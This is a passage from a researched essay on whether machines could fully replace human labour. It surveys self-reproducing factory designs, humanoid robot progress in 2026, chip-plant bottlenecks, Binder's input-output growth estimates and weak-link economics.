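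At most of these stages, then, machines do the routine work and people do the building, repairing and improvising.

### Von Neumann's machine and the lunar factory

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. His machine follows a set of instructions to build a new machine, then copies the instructions into it. Because the instructions are copied, they don't have to describe themselves. This answers an old objection that a self-reproducing machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on for ever.

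NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains how a machine could copy itself. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one and throws it back if it isn't. Once it has found and joined all the parts, it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the machine copies it directly.

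However, someone else supplies the parts. A robot that only put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would also "reproduce", even though somebody else had done nearly all the work. It would have almost no *closure*, which is the share of its parts, materials, energy and control that a self-reproducing system supplies itself.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to design a factory with full closure. Rockets would deliver 100 tons of machinery to the Moon. Some robots would melt the soil into paving slabs and others would mine it. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast and cut parts, assemble them and carry out repairs, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who both worked on the design, describe the figures as crude and intended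 mainly as a proof of principle.

The team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory whose robots were all steered by controllers on Earth might supply all its own parts and power but would still depend on people for information. A factory also has to make enough parts, and make them fast enough. Even if it could make every kind of bearing it used, it would still run down if it wore out twenty bearings a year and made only ten.

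On Earth, nobody expects a single robot to do all this. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and that reproduce only as a group. The world's industry already makes all its own machines this way, but with human workers, so only their labour remains to be replaced. But the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient group of industries could be.

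### Why the last few per cent are hard

The NASA team cites earlier studies estimating that certain kinds of manufacturing in space could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining parts, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. They were light but difficult to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Rare materials are one reason why the last few per cent cost so much. For each element, the amount of soil that the lunar factory must process is

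kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron but only 0.0014 per cent copper, and the team assumed that processing would recover 93 per cent of each. At that rate, each kilogram of a machine that is half iron and 1 per cent copper needs about 4 kilograms of soil for the iron and about 750 kilograms for the copper.

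The team made three estimates of what the factory would be built from. In all three, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would give more than 90 per cent closure, but full closure would take far more soil.

| Basis of the estimate | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| All materials in US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US consumption, simplified | 28 | 1,631 kg |
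| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

These numbers don't apply on Earth, where geology has concentrated copper into ores. But the ores are scattered around the world, so a system that uses 84 elements needs mines and transport in many places. The table also shows that redesigning the machines around fewer and more common elements could solve this problem.

Equipping a factory to make a missing part can also add to the list of parts it needs. A factory that can't make its own bearings needs a bearing machine, which may have parts the factory can't make either. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one requires half a new kind on average. Those 500 new kinds require another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000, and if it is one or more, the list never ends.

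Measuring closure by weight can also hide how much a system depends on imports. Chips weigh almost nothing, but an AI economy that made everything except its chips would stop within years as the old ones wore out. Importing the last 5 or 10 per cent was a sensible plan for a lunar factory because Earth was only a few days away, but an AI economy would have no outside supplier if every human died.

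### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots could in principle take over work designed for people without anyone having to rebuild the mine or the power station. Production is growing fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 humanoids installed in all of 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026) and more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Humanoids are still rare compared with ordinary industrial robots, most of which are fixed machines with one purpose. In 2025 China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, built 12,800 of them and 556,000 industrial robots, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

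Few humanoid robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at just over 22,000. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) counts about 19,100, with over 70 per cent in industrial and commercial use. These breakdowns differ less than they seem to if "commercial" includes robots that greet visitors in shops and amusement parks. In the third quarter, such service jobs drove most of the growth, while factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials.

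Some humanoids are now cheap. The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells personal robots from 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Unitree's G1 costs about $16,000 and its larger H1 about $90,000, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. But the work a cheap robot does can still be expensive if the robot is slow or keeps breaking. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A robot at half speed could match a person's eight-hour shift in sixteen hours, so slowness alone might not matter much. But the robot would have to keep working for that long, and makers publish little about how long their robots run between failures.

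The best-known factory trial is at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where the American company Figure says its robots worked for eleven months and helped build more than 30,000 cars. This is much better evidence than a video of a single task, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't show how often somebody had to step in. Tesla started making its Optimus robot on a production line in 2026 but is keeping the first ones for its own tests. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, says reliability is still a central obstacle.

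Independent tests of robots on unfamiliar tasks are also less informative than they could be. According to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), researchers usually test the AI models that control robots with 25 attempts or fewer under each set of conditions, and hardly ever report the margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 15 attempts out of 25, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 77 per cent. Even a robot that succeeds 25 times in a row could have a failure rate of 11 per cent, which at one task a minute would mean a failure about every nine minutes.

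Several projects are trying to improve how robot models are tested. *RoboChallenge* (2025) lets researchers test their models on the same real robots over the internet. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads the testing over many laboratories, but its volunteers often left tests unfinished and some rankings rest on few results, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* *RobotArena ∞* compared six models in simulation and found that they coped badly with small disturbances and with situations unlike their training data. Simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in a real workshop, so these models would probably do no better there, although newer ones might.

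The most automated factories don't rely on humanoids. In a "lights-out" factory, the machines can run with nobody on the floor, so the lights can stay off. In 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant in which robots would make other robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, FANUC expected the plant to start with 100 supervisory staff and annual output of about $70 million, and to reach $300 million with 200 staff within five years. That would have been less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that much output. The number of workers would still have doubled, even though each would have produced about twice as much as at the start.

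### Weak control or weak bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she's right about robots, better AI could quickly make many existing ones useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough, so even capable AI might not make robots useful until the bodies improve.

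If a robot couldn't do a job even with a skilled person controlling it remotely, better AI probably wouldn't be enough. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's account of such remote control. Operators could do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them, and they had no good way to feel the forces on its wrists. Holson guessed from videos that the robots were precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to plug in a cable. This supports Lee's view for delicate work, though the link between the operator and the robot may be part of the problem.

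### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, thinks hands are the main obstacle. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it. She takes seven seconds in the first film, but four times as long in the second, where her fingertips are numbed and she fumbles and drops the matches.

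Robot hands have nothing comparable. Most factory robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla have planned to train their robots on videos of people at work, hoping that enough examples will teach the robots dexterity. Similar methods worked for speech, images and text because, Brooks argues, engineers already knew how to record the important information and prepare it for a computer. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A video of someone picking up an egg shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press.

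Collier, the moderator of the Cotra–Lee debate, mentions a common reply that robots could use different senses. Self-driving cars can't see as well as people in every respect, but they make up for it with radar and lasers. Lee adds that people could redesign other machines to suit clumsy robots, for example with bigger knobs.

The match experiment partly supports these replies, since the woman did eventually light the match. A machine that took four times as long might be too slow to compete with human workers but still able to keep a power station going. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so a robot without any touch would be worse off. Brooks has a strong case against relying on video alone, but a weaker one against robot hands in general, because better sensors could supply the missing data, and he describes university experiments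 that record touch. He also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers would still have to discover how to build one.

### Durability and repair

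A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A robot with a good hand would still be of little use if it had to go back to the factory every week because of a worn-out elbow motor.

Durability sets a hard limit on robots that have to maintain themselves. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours before it wears out, and replacing it takes 1,200 hours of robot work, including mining and making parts. The robots then can't keep up their numbers, no matter how intelligent the AI is. If each robot lasts 3,000 hours instead, 1,800 hours are left for running power stations and making chips.

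Cotra asks whether one should simply extrapolate the trend, as with solar panels, once robots with good enough bodies exist and production is doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but he doesn't think reliability improves predictably. Ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo already handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly. Reaching 99.99 per cent meant cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and it was very hard to predict how long that would take.

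Lee's other example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but didn't. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profits held them back, but admits he doesn't know, so the example is better evidence that robots spread slowly than of why they do. Lee also concedes that weekly breakdowns would matter much less if the AI needed only a thousand bodies, because it could keep repairing and replacing them, but he thinks it would need tens of millions.

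### Specialised robots with a human helper

A company that can automate 95 per cent of a job may have little reason to automate the rest. Lee points out that for most tasks a simpler robot, bolted to the floor, is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid. A person only has to bring it parts or repair it. The company can then grow by adding more robots and helpers, much as FANUC planned to. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

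The remaining work can also need more people than its total hours would require. Suppose robots run 1,000 remote sites, and each site needs a person for a quarter of an hour a day. That is 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 full-time jobs. But if the sites are too far apart for anyone to travel between them, the sites will need 1,000 people, one for each.

Cotra answers that AI first took over easy mental tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, through special programs that engineers wrote for them. Later, training on a very wide range of text produced models that learned to write essays, answer questions and program at about the same time. She expects physical work to go the same way, with general-purpose robots taking over many of the remaining jobs together. Companies are starting to train robots by imitation and by trial and error.

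If this worked, it would undermine Lee's argument, because one robot could do a thousand odd jobs that aren't individually worth automating. But plenty of text already existed when companies began training language models on it, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. This is one reason Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than mental work. It also expects a stage in between, in which AI directs human workers much as Cotra and Lee imagined. Recordings from the workers' cameras might help train robots for the same jobs, though they would not include touch.

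Lee would take a rapid spread of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, but rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra cares less about the robots' shape. She thinks specialised machines could remove most of the human work, though she accepts that removing the rest might take humanoids or something more exotic.

### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

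Some work in a chip plant depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that nobody has written down. A TSMC engineer may know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a particular fault. This is why Lee thinks the industry would be so hard to restart without its staff.

Cotra gives two replies. AI companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. More general AI might not need this training, because it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

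Lee questions whether the profits would be so large. Replacing the staff would save their salaries but might not make the plant produce chips faster. Collier and Cotra respond that the main gain would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and attempts to make more in the United States have run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects the scarce resource is the knowledge that is hardest to write down.

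Training AI alongside the experts could plausibly work for common faults, since every repair provides an example. It helps less with faults that appear once in ten years. Trial and error could deal with rare faults, but a wafer spends months in the plant, so a mistake at an early step may not show up until much later. A cleverer AI would need fewer attempts, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

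### Biological and microscopic machines

Cotra doesn't think self-sufficient AI has to depend on robots like today's. Very capable AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, perhaps partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI itself might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

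This would avoid several of Lee's objections. Lee himself observes that living bodies can do things no machine of steel and plastic can, such as heal a cut finger, and that this may always give the human hand an advantage. Bacteria already have the closure that the lunar factory was meant to achieve. Each one takes simple materials from its surroundings and makes all its own parts, without relying on distant mines or engineers.

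But no bacterium can run an AI model or repair a power line, and nobody knows how to design one that could. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, though he thinks it might take decades to develop. Cotra expects that AI far more intelligent than the best scientists would discover radically new technology much faster. Until the new machines worked, though, the AI would run on ordinary chips and depend on whoever kept the power stations going.

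## How fast an economy without workers could grow

If robots could do all physical work, machines could build and repair everything they needed, including more robots. A shortage of workers would no longer limit how much the economy could produce. Its growth would depend on how quickly its mines, power stations and factories could produce a second set.

### Growth without new ideas

A rich country today can't double its output by building a copy of every factory, because it has nobody to staff the copies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this shortage has always been the main limit on physical production. He notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra machines would have no operators, so lasting growth in output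 per person has to come from better technology.

If robots replace the workers, the economy can build robots to run each new factory. It can then grow by building more of what it already has. If it could duplicate all its equipment, including the robots, every year, one factory would become two after one year, four after two, and 1,024 after ten, all of the same design.

New ideas could speed up growth further. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard models predict growth will keep accelerating if labour can grow along with output and a larger economy innovates more. It treats this as strong but not conclusive evidence, since there may be other bottlenecks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points to the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, which seems to undercut forecasts that rely on research speeding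 up further research. This fall doesn't affect Binder's main calculation, because he assumes that technology stops improving once machines can do all the work.

### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

Binder uses *input-output analysis*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry has.

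John von Neumann, who also worked out how a machine could copy itself, showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If nobody consumes anything, then for every good

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out equipment + g × amount in use as equipment

where g is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the maximum rate together.

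For example, an imaginary economy might have two industries and 100 identical machines, ten of which wear out each year. A machine in a factory makes one new machine and uses one unit of energy a year, while a machine in a power station produces four units.

| Machines in factories | Machines in power stations | Units of energy | New machines | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30% |
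| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 70% |
| 60 | 40 | 160 | 60 | 50% |

In the first row, 50 factory machines stand idle because they have no energy. In the last row, most of the energy is wasted. In the middle row, all the machines and energy are used, and the number of machines grows by 70 per cent a year, doubling in about 16 months.

If people took half of the 80 new machines for their own use, growth would fall to 30 per cent. If power stations produced only one unit of energy per machine, half the machines would have to work in them, and growth would fall to 40 per cent. And if each factory machine needed a human operator and there were only 80 operators, the factories would never make more than 80 machines a year, no matter how many machines stood idle.

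### Binder's results

Binder does the same calculation for the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of technical posts behind his article. The calculation covers 398 of the 402 industries and replaces their workers with robots and computer chips. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. Working 24 hours a day at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

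For mental work, he uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a million billion calculations per second. At that rate, one server with eight AI processors could replace more than a hundred workers, partly because it can run all year while people work only about 2,000 hours. But the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds another cost or delay to the rows above it.

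| What the calculation includes | Plants used as they are today | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and chips | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel needing twice the equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| About half of output consumed | 36 months | 26 months |

Binder's main result is that output could double roughly every year. He also says it would double every 20 months if half of it were reinvested. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays and the higher cost of mining and fuel, because the doubling time in the series is 26 months when they are included.

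His article also says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive wouldn't affect growth significantly. In the series, with plants staffed day and night, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth is still very fast, but the difference isn't trivial, and the uncertainty about how much computing power is needed to replace a worker is much larger than tenfold.

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up in a two-year building project could otherwise have more than doubled. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders use materials gradually, an average delay of six months means about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

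These rates apply to an economy that makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Machinery would make up 17 per cent of output, up from about 1 per cent today. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change enormously if machines made everything. Doubling physical output would therefore not double the value of haircuts or concerts.

### The first doubling, and faster methods

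Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, with plenty of shops and restaurants but few factories that make machine tools. In a separate calculation with 71 broader industries, Binder finds that the first doubling of overall production would take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and then about two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

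This boom might even increase the demand for workers at first. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories for a while.

The time to the first doubling of output would depend only weakly on the size of the initial investment. In a simplified version of his model, investing 13 per cent of GDP a year in a self-reproducing sector doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1 per cent a year still doubles it in about twelve, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

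The economy could also adapt its methods to robots. Mines and factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Binder also considers cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year.

Some old methods might become useful again if robots were cheap. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel, which made sense when wages were lower. Together, such changes reduce Binder's estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than his main result because nobody has run a whole economy this way.

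### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's study of an industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how physical production might speed up in three stages. In the first, AI monitors human workers through sensors, such as phone cameras and microphones, and advises each worker in real time. They estimate that each worker could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, while office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives about twelve, which they round to ten times today's physical output. They think this could happen within a few years.

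This estimate is probably too optimistic. The best firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, in which case it counts the same gain twice. Existing machines would also have to produce far more to reach ten times the output. Binder calculates that, with free labour, running every plant 168 hours a week speeds up growth only about 2.3 times.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to roughly half the value of its buildings and equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management.

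Their other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. But somebody would have to build new factories for the extra robots, and rushing this is expensive, so they again settle on about a year. They trust this method less, and elsewhere in the study they say the first doublings might take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

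The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and all these estimates depend on similar data about factories. Binder's estimate is still the more informative of the two, because he includes the industries that supply the factories.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. In less than six years there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling in under a week. This assumes that the same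 learning rate continues through eighteen doublings.

The third stage is *nanotechnology*, in which tiny machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of these machines might double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals prove that fast reproduction is physically possible, but fruit flies can't be instructed to build turbines. Extrapolating from experience is also unreliable at this scale, and their most aggressive calculation has robots doubling in less than a second.

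### Can chip plants keep up?

Chip-making may be the hardest industry to expand this fast. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is by someone who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip plants. It estimates that if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, chip production would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7 per cent. Growth in advanced chips would rise from 14 per cent to at most 18.2 per cent. Even at that rate, production takes just over four years to double, so a workforce of AIs that depended on new chips couldn't keep doubling every year unless each chip could do more and more work.

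This estimate covers only the first few years, when Binder also expects slow growth, so it doesn't rule out yearly doublings later. But it points to a weakness in his method. Data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output in his fast-growing economy, so even expensive chips hardly slow its growth. Yet a small industry can delay the others if nobody can expand it quickly. Binder's data on how much equipment each industry needs also cover only about 70 broad groups, so he treats a chip plant as typical of its group, even though it may need far more equipment.

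Chip buyers could probably afford much faster expansion, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main limit. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC invested $150 billion over five years, while Nvidia earned $100 billion using only a fifth of TSMC's capacity. These figures don't measure how quickly the makers of the most specialised equipment could expand.

### Energy and materials

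Energy is the tightest bottleneck in Binder's calculations. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18. The real doubling time would probably be longer, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep factories running through a winter night.

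Switching to solar power slows growth even more with the faster methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy without offices and other equipment for people would double in about 7 months on today's mix of energy, but in 17 months on solar power. Today's solar equipment takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to pay for its own replacement, longer than the equipment of any other industry in the comparison. Doubling times of four to eight months therefore depend on fossil fuels or much better solar technology.

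Better solar technology is physically possible. Binder describes thin panels designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, which would need far less material. A system of these panels, including storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometres, could generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for its factories and the delays in building them, it could double in about 16 days. This gives some physical support to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of weeks, but only for energy, and the system relies on solar materials that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more, because their supply chains are longer.

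Metals look like a smaller problem early on. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. Binder expects that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per ton, and mining iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Manufacturers could also use aluminium instead of copper in many cables and motors.

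Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth. This is less reassuring for an economy that doubles every year, because past economies usually had decades to find substitutes.

After more doublings, some materials would run short. Binder calculates that his thin solar panels would exhaust today's known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts. The world now uses about 18. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might do without caesium. Eventually land would run out too. Covering all of it with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 333 times today's use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in just over eight years, and if it doubled every three years, in about 25. Growth this fast couldn't last long on Earth unless machines needed less and less energy.

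### What the 2017 data can't show

The tables describe how American industry worked in 2017, with human workers and before the boom in AI data centres. Binder finds similar results for other rich countries, so the choice of country probably matters little. The age of the data is also a limited concern, because the economy could use newer technology if it was better than what the tables describe.

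A bigger problem is that the tables record averages, so they show how much equipment an industry needed at its usual size but not whether it could quickly grow many times larger. Leontief's successful steel prediction was a much easier test, since it covered only five years of fairly ordinary change. In Binder's economy, machinery's share of output would have to be sixteen times what it is today.

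Growth this fast would also need AI that can do the work. Binder assumes that AI able to do every job people can do remotely could also operate robots, and that the robots' bodies are already good enough, which Lee and Brooks dispute. If they are right, it would have to wait for better robots, and the tables don't show how long that would take.

### A possible speed without a date

Binder makes a good case that, once machines could do all the work, physical output could double in one to three years without any new technology. Much slower growth would be hard to explain by robot costs or ordinary construction delays alone. He thinks economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right about that.

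The calculation can't show whether or when machines will reach that point. Binder says nobody knows whether AI good enough to start the process will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also argues that regulation or a few remaining human tasks would only delay the growth, but the tables can't test this separate argument. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

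Machines could maintain, produce and improve all technology without human labour even in an economy that didn't grow, for example because its owners consumed everything left over after repairs. Whether technology will stop needing human labour this century therefore depends much less on whether the economy could double in one year or three than on whether machines can take over the last of the work.

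## What could keep human labour necessary

Some work could still need people, either because no machine can do it or because people don't let machines do it. Economists have mostly studied the first possibility, by asking how much a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back the rest of the economy. The second depends on habit, law and competition between countries, and some of the most direct evidence about it dates from 2026.

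### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to work. Better engines would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the accident to explain what economists call a *weak link*, a task whose slowness limits the whole process because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for it.

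In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea of weak links to AI. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what the computer should work out. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electric light, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

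Spending on computers suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that about 4.3 per cent of American business income went to computers in the dot-com boom, but only about 3 per cent does now, even though chips have become far more powerful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. But those computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so this is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly every task.

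### The ceiling on output

Suppose people do every task in an economy, and all tasks matter equally. Machines then take over all but a share s of the tasks, and do them so well that their results are never scarce. Output can still rise only to a ceiling, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This elasticity is 0 if tasks can't replace each other at all and gets closer to 1 as they replace each other more easily.

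In the standard model,

output = (average over all tasks of amount^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

If every task starts at an amount of 1, output is also 1. Because σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task done in unlimited amounts adds nothing to the average. Only the human tasks, a share s of the total, still add to it. If people do the same amount of each as before, output rises to s^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

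But automation also frees workers. If they all move into the remaining tasks, the amount of each rises by a factor of 1/s, and so does output. Multiplying the two gains gives

ceiling = s^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times its original level output could reach if 5 per cent of tasks stayed human.

| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
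| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

In the workshop that automated cutting but not assembly, σ is 0 and s is 20 per cent, so output could rise at most fivefold.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily machines replace workers, at 0.3, based on a review of many estimates. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti treat all such figures as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of automating new tasks. The gain differs twentyfold depending on whether workers can change jobs. In discussing an economy in which 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated, Jones and Tonetti count only the smaller gain, which assumes that workers stay in their jobs.

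The same choice explains why some economists' estimates look so small. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work without limit, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth. They assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that the displaced office workers stay idle. If those workers all moved to physical work and doubled the amount of it, GDP would rise by about 48 per cent in the same model.

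### Testing Binder's reply

Binder doesn't think such a ceiling would matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. The 20-fold figure is the ceiling at σ = 0, where no task can substitute for another, so his argument doesn't depend on substitution being easy.

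However, Binder's figure holds only if the one task in 20 is a share of the work people do today. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 per cent of all tasks in American business by 2023, which left 19 per cent to people. If people kept 5 per cent of *all* tasks, workers could only move from that 19 per cent into the remaining 5. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, output could then rise less than fourfold at σ = 0, and about 8.5-fold at σ = 0.3.

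The 81 per cent is itself uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had a chatbot list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, a method they call "heroic". One of their main results is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If tasks were really automated half as fast as the chatbot estimated, that figure would fall to 0.1.

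Fast growth would also leave less time to automate the last tasks. Output would take about thirteen years to grow 20-fold if it doubled every three years, but only a little over four if it doubled every year. That might not be enough time if the last machines needed years of durability tests, or if their reliability improved as unpredictably as that of self-driving cars.

Workers freed by automation might not be able to do the remaining tasks, either. If the remaining work was repairing the machines in chip plants, an unemployed accountant would need years of training, and some of the necessary knowledge isn't in any textbook. Output would then level off closer to the lower ceiling.

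But reaching a ceiling would only slow growth. Researchers could keep trying to automate the last tasks, and they would have better reasons to.

### Who would automate the last tasks?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would concentrate on the bottleneck tasks because that would be most profitable. He also suggests adding to the model digital workers, whose numbers companies could increase much faster than the human population grows.

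The model supports his point about the money. In the version where people must always do some tasks, the share of income that goes to machines eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing. Nearly all income then goes to the people doing the remaining tasks, so anyone who built a machine to replace them could make a fortune.

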